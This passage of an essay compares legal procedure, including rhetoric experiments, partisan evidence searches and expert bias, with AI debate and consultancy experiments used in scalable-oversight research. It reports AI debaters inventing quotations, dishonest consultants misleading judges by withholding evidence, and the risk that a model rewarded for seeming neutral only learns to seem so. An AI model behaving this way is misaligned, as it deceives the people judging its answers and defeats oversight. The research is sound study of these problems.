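They applied each method to the true accusation in some debates and the false one in others. Two versions of every combination, plus one unaltered debate per story, made 68 debates. Each participant judged one debate, and the analysis included 369 people.

The manipulations moved choices an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The researchers treated true and false accusations the same way, so the shift favoured that side whether it was right or wrong. If only dishonest advocates used these methods, the same shift would make verdicts less accurate.

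Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point average is half of that difference. In the unaltered debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so the manipulations produced a visible gain only for second speakers. But only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the comparison may have been too small to detect a gain for first speakers.

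No single method had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for verbosity, but each came from only about 75 judges. The experiment supports the claim that presentation matters, but it doesn't show which kind of presentation a court should worry about most.

The researchers also selected manipulations that were likely to work. They first showed each debate to six AI models, kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away, and replaced the rest. Ordinary long-windedness or jargon might therefore have an effect of less than 8.6 points. But a trial lawyer who rehearses before a mock jury makes a similar selection, so the figure may be more relevant to a well-funded lawyer than to an average one.

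A more important limit for the comparison with trials is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues reused the other side's speeches from the unaltered debate, so its rebuttal answered the plain version of the case. In a trial, if the prosecutor called the shopkeeper's guess at the car's speed a "visual kinematic assessment", the defence lawyer could point out to the jury that it was a guess. The results show that rhetoric can work even when the judge hears an opponent, but an opponent who could respond to the rhetoric might reduce its effect.

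### Order, difficulty and noticing the trick

Judges in the detective experiment were right only a little over half the time, with or without the manipulations. The debates were difficult because readers had found the false suspect plausible. The experiment also had no direct baseline or consultancy, so it can't show whether hearing two sides helped.

Accuracy was 63% when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an advantage for the first speaker. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, with the correct accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where that debater went first may have been easier. An experiment that reversed the order within each story could help show which explanation is right. It would also be useful to courts, because one lawyer always has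 to speak first.

After choosing a suspect, participants said which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. These people had chosen that side's suspect 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case. They were also no more accurate than the rest (52% against 51%), perhaps because a judge who discounts manipulative arguments will sometimes discount a true one.

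People also reported noticing bias in 49% of the debates the researchers had left unaltered, compared with 55% of the manipulated ones. Familiarity with the particular method did not change how often they followed it. These results give little support for giving jurors a general warning about rhetoric, since it would help only if jurors could tell when it applied.

### What an opponent can and cannot correct

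An opponent can most easily correct a judge's belief when the judge holds it only because they haven't thought of an alternative. A juror may assume that the driver was at fault because no other explanation comes to mind. The defence lawyer can offer one, supported by the passenger's testimony, without knowing what the juror had assumed. The arguments for both answers may have helped participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues in the same way, by giving them a reason to doubt a model they would otherwise have trusted.

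A belief that rests on many years of experience or on political loyalty is harder to correct. The lawyer may not know that the juror holds it, and can answer it only with the evidence in one case. Some of it will probably remain even after the juror hears both sides fairly, as it did among the sceptics who judged claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Courts can sometimes exclude a juror with such a belief, but it is harder to replace Bentham's judge, whose long experience of criminals leads him to expect guilt.

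Rhetoric is different because both advocates have a reason to use it. If the prosecutor and the defence lawyer are equally good at it, their efforts might cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they gave the manipulation to only one side. If one lawyer is better at it, the difference can distort the verdict, as other differences in skill do. Competition does not reliably eliminate rhetorical tricks, as the AI critics trained on mathematics problems showed. Taking a side may also bias lawyers and expert witnesses, so an opponent can introduce new distortions while correcting old ones.

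Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, so that they assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before choosing a side. Legal scholars have proposed similar aids for real judges. Participants' written explanations give some reason to think a checklist might help. In the necklace story, the useful clue was a set of heel marks in a carpet, while the false accusation drew attention to a colonel's large pockets. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. But relying on physical evidence did not help in the quarterback story, and across all four stories the judges who did so sided with the manipulated debater about as often as the others.

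## How advocates search for evidence and shape it

Before the speeches in the driver's case, someone has to find the passenger, ask what colour the light was and decide whether the jury will hear the answer. Debate experiments usually leave these steps out. Both debaters start with the same complete story, and where software verifies the quotations, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, neither can alter the text.

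Much of the legal dispute concerns what lawyers do before they argue a case. Freedman expects partisan lawyers to find more of the relevant facts than anyone else would, while Frankel expects them to hide the ones that hurt their case. Researchers have tested both expectations. They have also studied the danger that a partisan's involvement changes what a witness remembers or what an expert concludes, which cannot happen when the evidence is a printed story.

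### Law students buying facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested an early statement of Freedman's thesis. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case much like the tavern brawl in their 1972 experiment. Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenters. Each fact cost more than the last, just as a lawyer finds it harder to trace a distant witness than one at the scene. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

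Half of the students were partisans. The researchers told them to advance one party's interests and that their pay depended partly on winning. The other half were neutral, with instructions to help the judge decide fairly and accurately and no financial stake in the result. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable to that student's side. (For neutral students, who had no side, the percentage refers to one of the two parties.)

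| Favourable share of the facts found | Facts bought by neutral students | Facts bought by partisans |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 18.3 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant (p < 0.033). Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped searching once they felt sure about the case, whereas partisans with a weak case had to continue until they had enough favourable facts for some hope of winning.

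In uneven cases, two partisans together searched only slightly more than two neutral students. The partisan with the weak side bought 27.5 facts on average and the other bought 17.0, for a total of 44.5, while neutral pairs bought 42.5. Pairs of students presented between 18 and 20 different facts to the judge on average, with no reliable difference between the arrangements. These results are evidence against the general claim that partisans uncover more, though they support the narrower claim that partisans who are losing do.

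Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. When the facts were evenly balanced, the judge still received an even balance from the two partisans together, because each supplied the facts the other omitted. When the facts were split 25–75, the judge received a split of about 36–64.

The published averages show that those eleven points came from unequal effort. A partisan who buys 27.5 facts, a quarter of them favourable, has about seven to present. An opponent who buys 17, three-quarters of them favourable, has about thirteen. Seven out of twenty is 35%, very close to what the judge received. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have seen a 25–75 split even though each side hid everything unfavourable, so the hiding by itself did little to the balance.

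### Limits of the experiment

Each student had only one case. Diamond and Zeisel, a psychologist and a professor of law and sociology who reviewed the research in 1977, thought this undermined the finding about effort. An overburdened public defender with an unpromising case may seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a client with better prospects. The poorly paid appointed lawyers in Philadelphia also had little reason to prepare thoroughly. If real lawyers give up on weak cases, they won't do the extra searching, and the shift towards the weaker side could disappear or reverse.

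The students also sat in separate cubicles and never reacted to each other's evidence. The researchers paired them afterwards. But Diamond and Zeisel's main complaint was that the series of experiments exaggerated the contrast between legal systems. In Europe, too, lawyers on both sides suggest most of the evidence.

Lind and colleagues did include a less extreme arrangement, with one partisan and one neutral lawyer, which they compare to German criminal courts. In those courts, the defence lawyer serves the client, and the prosecutor is less of an advocate for the state than an American prosecutor is. The next table shows the balance of facts that reached the judge, with the defence's share first.

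| Facts found | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan defence, neutral prosecutor | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75 | About 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 | About 50–50 |
| 75–25 | About 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 (by symmetry) |

A driver with a weak case does almost as well against a neutral prosecutor as against a partisan one. The difference is largest when the driver's case is strong, because a partisan prosecutor then works harder and reduces the driver's advantage. On these figures, partisanship mainly helps weak prosecutions, which is a problem for the view that adversarial trials protect the accused.

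Another objection to partisan searching is its cost. Zywicki explains in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* that the economist Tullock saw litigants as competitors who spend money to win a prize, with little benefit to anyone else. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. In their game, the side that spends more wins, but the party in the right gets a head start, which represents the judge's own inquiry. For damages *D* and a head start *h*, the model predicts average total spending of *D* − *h*. Participants did spend less when the head start was larger.

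The law students did not get into such an arms race. In balanced cases, two partisans bought about 39 facts between them, compared with 43 for two neutral lawyers. The students probably behaved differently from the game's players because spending in the game directly raised a player's chance of winning, while a law student who bought a fact might find that it helped the other side.

### When the shift corrects the evidence and when it misleads

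Lind and colleagues defend the shift as a protection against bad luck in the search. The facts that lawyers find may not be typical of all the facts that exist. Neutral lawyers pass this error on to the judge unchanged, while partisans reduce it. The researchers also acknowledge that if the facts found are typical, the shift makes the stronger party's case look weaker than it is.

Suppose that 25% of the facts found favour the driver. Among the facts presented, the share favouring the driver is 25% with neutral lawyers and 36% with partisans. Partisans give the more accurate picture if the true share, among all the facts, is above the midpoint of 30.5%, and neutral lawyers do if it is below. If the true share is 50%, partisans are off by 14 points and neutral lawyers by 25. If it is 10%, partisans are off by 26 points and neutral lawyers by 15.

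Which is more likely depends partly on how many facts anyone has found. Assume that facts turn up at random and that every true share was equally likely before the search. If *f* of the first *n* facts favour the driver, the best estimate of the driver's true share is

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The best estimate is 33% when one fact out of four is favourable, and 27% when five out of twenty are. Moving the judge from 25% to 36% therefore brings the judge closer to the best estimate after four facts, but further from it after twenty. Partisan searching should help most where the first investigation gathered little evidence, for example if the police spoke to only four people at the junction.

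Police officers who suspect the driver will tend to look for evidence against the driver, so the facts they find are not a random selection. That is a good reason to have a partisan defence lawyer, but it does not justify the extra effort that a partisan prosecutor puts into a weak case.

Factfinders also weigh evidence rather than simply counting it, so clear footage of the light would outweigh ten uncertain witnesses. The experiment recorded no verdicts, and a 36–64 balance still favours the same side as a 25–75 one. Lind and colleagues think the shift fits best with a rule that demands overwhelming proof, because a reduced majority may no longer meet that standard.

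Economic theory gives a separate reason to expect a tilt towards the weaker side. *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016) models parties who choose how to interpret evidence that already exists. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. When the court cannot perfectly tell which interpretation is more likely, its decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme one, without anyone having to search harder for evidence.

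In debate experiments where only the debaters can read the story, the argument about unlucky searches gives adversarial procedure no advantage, because the debaters have the whole text, with no unrepresentative sample to correct. The side with few favourable passages is usually defending the wrong answer, and its extra effort can then only mislead the judge. When debate still helps the judge, it must do so in some other way, such as by exposing omissions.

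Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by charging debaters for each page they open. They could then see whether the losing side reads more, as the law students did. If every question had a known answer, they could also see whether the extra reading made verdicts more accurate, which Lind and colleagues could not check.

### What a factfinder can learn from silence

A lawyer who finds a damaging fact may keep quiet about it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that this silence need not mislead anyone.

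Suppose the driver's car has a device that recorded its speed as 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h, each equally likely. The driver can show the recording or withhold it, but cannot forge it, and wants the jury to believe that the speed was low. A jury that sees no recording might guess 45, the average. But a driver recorded at 30 or 40 would do better by showing the recording, so the jury should suspect that a driver who withholds it was going at 50 or 60, an average of 55. That gives a driver recorded at 50 a reason to show it too. Only a driver recorded at 60 would still withhold it, so a jury that follows this reasoning through will treat a missing recording as proof of 60.

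This requires a very suspicious jury, but competition between the parties can make the suspicion unnecessary. Suppose a naive jury guesses 45 whenever it sees no recording, and the prosecutor also has a copy. The driver shows the recording if the speed was 30 or 40, and the prosecutor shows it if the speed was 50 or 60. The jury learns the truth every time without having to think about anyone's motives. This is a more precise version of Freedman's hope for opposing lawyers.

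The argument fails if the prosecutor has no copy of the recording and the jury is naive. A driver recorded at 60 then keeps quiet, and the jury believes the car was going 45.

It can also fail with a perfectly rational jury if silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose half of all such recorders are broken, and the jury can't tell which. Drivers recorded at 50 and 60 will now withhold their recordings, because the jury can't distinguish them from drivers who have none. Without a recording, the jury's best estimate of a driver's speed is about 48, so even the driver recorded at 50 has no reason to disclose it. Dishonest human consultants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues exploited the same uncertainty when they told judges that the story contained no evidence for the other side.

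The law may forbid the inference. Diamond and Zeisel note that American jurors are not allowed to draw conclusions from a defendant's refusal to testify, whereas the European courts they describe could. They add that nobody has found an effective way to keep the thought out of jurors' minds.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing evidence is expensive, adding informed parties can leave a factfinder worse off. Each party expects the others' evidence to correct some of the suspicion that its own silence creates, so it has less reason to disclose. If concealing evidence is expensive instead, each party has more reason to disclose, because it gains less by hiding evidence when it expects the others to expose it.

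The experimental evidence is partly encouraging. Guerra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins in which competition between two expert witnesses led them to tell the truth and helped their listeners make better decisions.

Law students acting as partisans disclosed slightly more unfavourable facts when they expected a partisan opponent than when they expected a neutral one. Lind and colleagues scored each presentation from 0, for the same mix of facts that the student had found, to 1, for the most favourable mix possible. Partisans averaged 0.85 against another partisan and 0.95 against a neutral opponent (p < 0.03). Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the students expected a partisan opponent to reveal the unfavourable facts and hoped to reduce the damage by disclosing them first. Criminal defence lawyers often ask their own clients about a criminal record in court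 for the same reason.

Lind and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the stronger motivation made partisans mistake unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Students who overestimated the share of favourable facts did tend to give less one-sided presentations (a correlation of −0.60). If this explanation is right, the partisans disclosed the extra facts by accident, and more perceptive lawyers would disclose less.

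### A clue about the hidden fact

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and their colleagues ran a series of experiments to test what happens when only one party knows the decisive fact. *Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Legal Procedure*, a working paper by Dusek, Vyborna and colleagues (1997), gave the first account, and the main results followed in 2000. As Guerra and colleagues summarise the design, a "referee" had to decide between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who deserved to lose. Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would discredit his own case.

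Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled how the facts emerged, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the fact-finding, and the parties were merely witnesses with an interest in the result. The researchers also varied whether Mr. Right knew nothing about the damaging fact (private information) or had a clue to its content (correlated information).

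When the information was private, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the hidden fact more often and produced more accurate decisions, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue.

The driver's case suggests why. If the prosecutor has never heard of the passenger, a neutral official who routinely asks the driver who else was in the car is more likely to find out about them. But if a bystander has told the prosecutor that somebody got out on the passenger's side, the prosecutor knows what to ask and has a strong reason to keep asking. An official without that clue may never raise the subject, and under a strict inquisitorial procedure the prosecutor has to wait until the official does.

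The researchers also looked at cases where the fact stayed hidden. The economist Hyun Song Shin had predicted that adversarial decisions would be more accurate when one party was better informed, because the decision-maker would count it against that party if it failed to produce evidence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that their decision-makers did not reason this way. According to Guerra and colleagues, the 2004 version of the analysis found inquisitorial decisions more accurate in these cases.

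Decision-makers under the adversarial procedure were also more likely to split the amount at stake equally. That would reward concealment, since a party who deserved nothing could receive half. A criminal jury can't divide a verdict, though it can reach something like a compromise by convicting on a lesser charge.

### Which of the two situations AI debates resemble

In a standard debate over a hidden story, the honest debater has the decisive passage itself and not just a clue. This is closer to correlated than to private information, though the honest debater has much more than correlated information would provide. The success of debate in these experiments therefore fits the finding that adversarial procedure works when the opponent is informed.

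However, the AI experiments usually compare debate with a single consultant, whereas the referee in the inquisitorial procedure could question both parties. An advantage of debate over consultancy therefore matches only part of the comparison between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Even with complete information, honest debaters sometimes failed to present the evidence they had.

A better test would remove the decisive passage from the honest debater's copy of the story. The researchers would supply a clue, such as the name of the chapter the passage came from, in some cases but not others. Separate judges would question both debaters themselves instead of watching a debate. If the results of Block and colleagues carry over, debate should do better than the judge's questioning when there is a clue and worse when there isn't. Until someone runs such a test, applying the AI results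 to a trial where only one lawyer knows about a witness extends them to a situation the experiments did not include.

Courts can change how much evidence the two sides share. *Ordering Proof* (Spottswood 2015) describes how adversarial systems require the parties to investigate, disclose and obtain evidence from each other before a civil trial. Where this exchange works well, as it often might with company records or a car's speed data, both lawyers have much the same evidence, and the AI debate results become more relevant. It works less well for the passenger if only the defence knows there was one. On this reading, the AI experiments support compulsory evidence-sharing at least as much as they support having opposing lawyers.

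### Witnesses and experts who take a side

An opponent who knows about an omitted fact can supply it, but restoring a witness's changed memory is much harder. In experiments that the psychologists Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar published in 1980, people who had witnessed an incident spoke to someone playing a lawyer and then testified about it. Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to give testimony that leaned towards that lawyer's side.

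Suppose the defence lawyer asks the passenger several times whether the light had only just changed. By the trial, the passenger may sincerely remember it as amber. The prosecutor can show in cross-examination that the interviews took place, but nobody can find out what the passenger would have said without them. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022) cites a review of experiments that found safeguards such as cross-examination largely ineffective against mistaken eyewitnesses.

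The inquisitorial model avoids the problem by keeping lawyers away from witnesses. Practice in Germany is less strict. Spottswood cites a German litigator who called contact between lawyers and witnesses "not typical" but also "not extraordinarily rare". Police officers have to interview witnesses in either system, and an officer who already has a theory about the driver could influence a witness's memory in much the same way.

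Experts have less excuse for favouring one side, since they can go back to the same documents. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested for this bias in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, using identical files and standard scoring methods. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The effect was larger for the scoring method that relied more on the expert's own judgment.

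Since the researchers assigned the experts to sides, the experts' prior opinions can't explain the difference. In real cases, lawyers can also look for an expert who already agrees with them, which adds a second distortion. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side and an inquisitorial court that takes the average of a neutral sample.

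Suppose five engineers would estimate the car's speed at 42, 46, 48, 50 and 54 km/h. A court that hears only the lowest and highest estimates and splits the difference gets 48, which is also the average of all five. If the estimates were 46, 47, 48, 50 and 64, the average would be 51, but splitting the difference would give 55. Letting both sides select their evidence does little harm when the extremes are equally far from the average, and more when one is much further away. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better, because the parties' better information can make up for their bias.

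Factfinders do not reliably spot weak experts. Engel describes an experiment in which judges' reactions did not depend on whether the expert testimony was valid and reliable. If that is common, a second expert may give the judge a reason to doubt the first without showing which one to believe.

### Lawyers who come to believe their own case

The side lawyers take affects their own judgment of a case. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant, or act as the judge in a classroom exercise on a Supreme Court insider trading case. Afterwards, he asked them who would really win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The students acting as judges were in between.

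Most of the students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. In some classes, Spamann reminded half of them to answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect. A more demanding exercise may work better. In an earlier experiment he cites, people lost a similar bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own case.

The students were predicting the answer to a legal question and had no witnesses to interview. But a defence lawyer who becomes convinced within an hour that the light was green could easily ask the passenger leading questions without meaning to, or stop looking for evidence that it was red. In that case, a professional rule against deliberate coaching would leave much of the problem unsolved.

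### Whether AI debaters can distort evidence

AI debaters misrepresent evidence when nothing stops them. They invented quotations in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Inventing a quotation is more like forging a document than influencing a witness, because the original text survives and an opponent or software can compare the quotation with it.

The nearest equivalent to the passenger would be another AI model that had read the account of the collision. The two debaters would interview it before it testified to a judge who could not see the account. The study by Recchia and colleagues gives some reason to expect the interviews to affect its testimony. When participants questioned a model about its wrong answers, it sometimes went on to support the right one.

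When the witness is a model, researchers could measure the distortion directly by putting the judge's questions to a copy that neither debater had interviewed. They could also test a model for the experts' bias by telling one copy that the prosecution had hired it and another that the defence had, then asking both to assess the same file. Sheppard and Vidmar used human witnesses, so they could only compare groups of different people.

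## Two advocates compared with one neutral investigator

Suppose the state gave the whole inquiry in the driver's case to one official, who had to find and question the shopkeeper and the passenger, then report what happened. In the experiments where debate beat consultancy, judges did better with two advocates than with one source of information, but that source was never neutral, so the results are not clear evidence against this plan.

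### Why a consultant is not an investigating judge

A consultant argues for an assigned answer, while an investigating judge is supposed to find the right one. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, where a system may learn to sound truthful without being truthful, and not as a model of an inquisitorial trial. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which also kept the two answers equally likely, as in debate. They acknowledge that a system trained in the ordinary way might be right more than half the time.

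The closest legal equivalent to consultancy would be a trial where a coin toss decides which side gets the only lawyer, and nobody proposes such a system. A mistaken investigator also behaves differently from a dishonest consultant. An investigator who wrongly concludes that the light was green may have asked the shopkeeper too few questions, but has no motive to leave the shopkeeper's statement out of the file, whereas the dishonest consultants succeeded largely by withholding that kind of evidence.

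Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent can limit the harm done by a dishonest adviser, but not that adversarial procedure is more accurate than inquisitorial procedure.

### How often a single adviser has to be right

The results with human advocates allow a rough estimate of how honest a single adviser would have to be to match a debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them in 40% of sessions, so judges were right in the other 60%. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those, because 74% is midway between 60% and 88%. If *c* is the share of honest consultants, the judge's accuracy is

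*A* = 0.88*c* + 0.60(1 − *c*)

This reaches 84% when *c* is about 86%. If 95% of consultants were honest, accuracy would be nearly 87%, slightly better than debate.

The calculation is only an illustration. Michael and colleagues reported how often dishonest consultants succeeded, but the 88% is inferred by assuming an even split between honest and dishonest consultants. There were only 96 consultancies, so chance could have moved both figures by several points. If debate's true accuracy were 80%, a single adviser would match it by being honest 71% of the time. If judges were right only 84% of the time with honest consultants, the adviser would have to be honest every time to match debate.

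The calculation also fails for the sessions with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one, so on these figures a consultant that argued for the right answer more often would make judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gave the judge a clear signal, while an honest consultant could never remove all of the judge's doubts.

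A more basic problem is that judges would behave differently if they knew that the adviser was usually honest. If they accepted every answer, their accuracy would equal *c*. An adviser who was right 95% of the time would give them 95% accuracy instead of 87%, although they would accept all of the adviser's mistakes. People do not use this strategy consistently. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who had not read arguments for both answers scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer (p = 0.003).

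Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing an adviser who is usually right. In their open consultancies, the model chose which answer to argue for. On the hidden-article questions, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges did better when it had no opponent. That fits the estimate of 86%, but the judges and advocates were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Recchia and colleagues cite other researchers who have objected to consultancy as a baseline. Fabien Roger argued in 2024 that a strong baseline needs a consultant that chooses its side and is rewarded in training for convincing the evaluator. In 2025, Sudhir and colleagues criticised consultancy with assigned answers and proposed measuring how well a protocol encourages truth-telling over deception.

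The figures from Michael and colleagues allow a similar rough calculation. The table shows how often the judge sided with an advocate. The human consultancy figures again assume an even split.

| Advocates and protocol | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| People, debate | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
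| GPT-4, consultancy | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
| GPT-4, debate | 78% | 22% | 56 points |

Facing an opponent considerably increased honest advocates' advantage over dishonest ones when the advocates were people, but that advantage was about the same with or without an opponent when the advocate was GPT-4. Unlike the judge's overall accuracy, this comparison does not depend on how often the researchers assigned advocates the wrong answer.

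The comparison is relevant to an investigator only if the investigator gains by persuading somebody. An official who is promoted for securing convictions is in much the same position as a consultant, so these results are a reason to want a defence lawyer in that official's cases. They are less relevant to an official whose career does not depend on the outcome.

### Langbein's case for court-led inquiry

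*The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), by the legal scholar John Langbein, is a well-known defence of judge-led investigation. Gross summarises the argument and disputes part of it in *The American Advantage* (1987).

Suppose the pedestrian's family sues the driver in Germany. The judge reads the parties' claims, calls in the lawyers and tries to settle the dispute. If that fails, the judge hears the witnesses who seem most useful. The shopkeeper might resolve the question of the light at the first hearing, and the judge could then stop. If not, the judge holds another hearing with other witnesses. In the United States, both sides collect and review the evidence before the trial and then present it again in court. Because they have to present everything at a single trial, they also prepare for every point that might matter.

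A German judge dictates summaries of the testimony and has to explain the findings in a detailed written judgment. A higher court can then review the facts as well as the law. A jury usually gives no reasons for its verdict.

Langbein believes that German procedure is cheaper, faster and more likely to reach the correct result than American procedure. Gross accepts that it is cheaper and faster but considers the question of accuracy "too murky to call". Courts rarely have outside evidence of who was right. Most disputes also end without a trial, so a fair comparison would have to count the mistakes in American settlements and plea bargains. Gross does not think the experiments by Thibaut, Walker and Lind help, because their subjects were students, who lack the training that both systems depend on. Compared with students, American lawyers are better at building a partisan case, and German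 judges are probably better at resisting their own biases.

Gross thinks German courts are probably more consistent, because professional judges decide cases and higher courts check their reasons. If similar cases get different results, some of them must be wrong, but a consistent court may make the same mistake every time.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors questioned much of Langbein's account in 1988. Their article's subtitle was a plea for "more details and fewer generalities" in comparative scholarship. Murray cites them in *A Comparative Law Experiment* on how hard it is to compare the two systems' efficiency, accuracy or fairness.

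### One collision under both procedures

Murray tried a more direct comparison in 1997 by having his students at Harvard Law School act out the same lawsuit under American and German procedure. The case happens to resemble the driver's. A passenger injured in a collision at a junction sued the driver of the other car, who was certain that she had stopped at the stop sign. A neighbour had seen her car enter without stopping.

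In the American version, the lawyers began with a full set of witness statements and medical reports. The judge had seen little of this evidence at the pretrial conference, so could do little to narrow the dispute or suggest a fair settlement. In the German version, the lawyers had only their client's account and public documents such as the police report. They put what they knew into detailed written claims, and a few minutes of discussion reduced the dispute to three issues. The judges decided to hear the neighbour, whom the passenger's lawyer had named as a witness without interviewing her. They also appointed the passenger's own doctor as the court's expert.

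Murray did not think a single simple case could show that either system was better. The same students acted as factfinders in both trials, so they already knew the case when the second began. There was also no known correct answer about whether the driver had stopped. Researchers could avoid both problems by using separate factfinders for each trial and a staged or recorded collision.

Even in the German version, the judges considered only witnesses whom the parties had proposed. Cavallini and Cirillo, in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, argue that "inquisitorial" is a misleading name for civil procedure in continental Europe. Only the parties can introduce facts, and the judge has very limited power to order particular evidence. The real differences lie mainly in how the parties prepare and disclose their cases, how involved the judge is, and who questions the witnesses.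 (In criminal cases, the state does investigate.)

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters chose the evidence, but the judge asked questions, demanded particular passages and decided when to stop. A German civil judge also does these things, while a traditional American jury mostly listens, which makes it harder to treat AI debate as an American trial. The active judge, as well as the second advocate, may have contributed to the 84% accuracy in those debates. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the same debaters argue before some judges who can question them and others who must stay silent.

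### What keeps a neutral official honest

Michael and colleagues compare AI debate with litigation. They review complaints that trial outcomes depend on the lawyers' skill and money, that lawyers surprise each other with evidence they kept secret, and that long trials push people into plea bargains. They note that AI developers can avoid some of these problems. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled, and a long debate between them costs much less than a long trial.

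They also consider whether a single neutral AI could act as an investigating magistrate. They answer that developers would first have to give it an incentive to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. Developers can reward the AI for correct answers when they know them, but when nobody can check the answers, rewarding it for seeming neutral may teach it only to seem neutral.

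The objection to a neutral AI doesn't rule out a reasonably honest human official, because a court system can choose candidates for their ability and commitment and make sure that they gain nothing from either result. Gross makes a similar point against Fuller's claim that an investigator will fix on a theory too early. Good doctors learn to doubt their first diagnosis, and Gross expects good investigating judges to do the same. On this view, the judges' accuracy depends largely on how well the system selects, trains and supervises them.

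But part of the objection still applies. The people who supervise judges rarely know the correct answer either, so they have to reward something they can observe, such as the number of cases a judge completes or how many judgments survive an appeal. A judge could learn to do well on these measures without becoming more accurate. A well-written judgment might make a mistake harder to notice. Neither Gross nor Michael and colleagues offer evidence on how often this happens.

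German criminal procedure offers a partial safeguard. The defence can read the investigators' file and ask the investigators to look into claims they have overlooked. In the driver's case, the defence lawyer could point out that nobody had interviewed the passenger. This would give the official a well-informed critic without leaving each side to run its own investigation. Most debate experiments do not test this arrangement, because both advocates present a case and no neutral investigator has gone first.

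### When partisans might beat an equally informed official

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1996, published in a journal in 1998), Shin concludes that two partisans do better than an honest neutral official, even if the official is on average as well informed as they are. This is because the benefit of improving one party's information grows as that party becomes better informed, while the official's information has no such increasing returns.

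A simplified example, which is not Shin's own model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the light was equally likely to have been red or green. The driver has proof of the colour 90% of the time and the prosecutor 50% of the time. Neither can forge proof, and each shows it only when it helps their own side. The official finds proof 70% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise guesses, so the official is right 85% of the time.

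Under adversarial procedure, the court hears from the two parties instead. If neither shows any proof, the court should conclude that the light was red, because the driver would probably have had proof of a green light. The court is then right every time the light was red and 90% of the time when it was green, or 95% overall. The court can infer the colour from the driver's silence because the driver is usually well informed, but it can't infer anything about the colour from an official's failure to find proof.

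If the prosecutor has proof with probability 50% and the driver with probability *q*, the court's accuracy is

*A* = (1 + max(*q*, 0.5)) / 2

Raising *q* from 30% to 50% does not change accuracy, but raising it from 50% to 90% increases accuracy from 75% to 95%. This is a simple form of increasing returns. If both parties had proof 70% of the time, the court would be right 85% of the time, the same as the official.

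The advantage depends on the court knowing which party is better informed and drawing the right conclusion from silence. If the court guesses when neither party shows proof, its accuracy falls to 85%. If it wrongly believes the prosecutor is better informed, it will take silence to mean that the light was green, and its accuracy falls to 75%. The decision-makers tested by Block and Parker did not draw Shin's inference, and American jurors are not allowed to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. The argument is therefore more persuasive for civil disputes between well-informed parties than for the criminal charge against the driver.

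### Two extremes or an average

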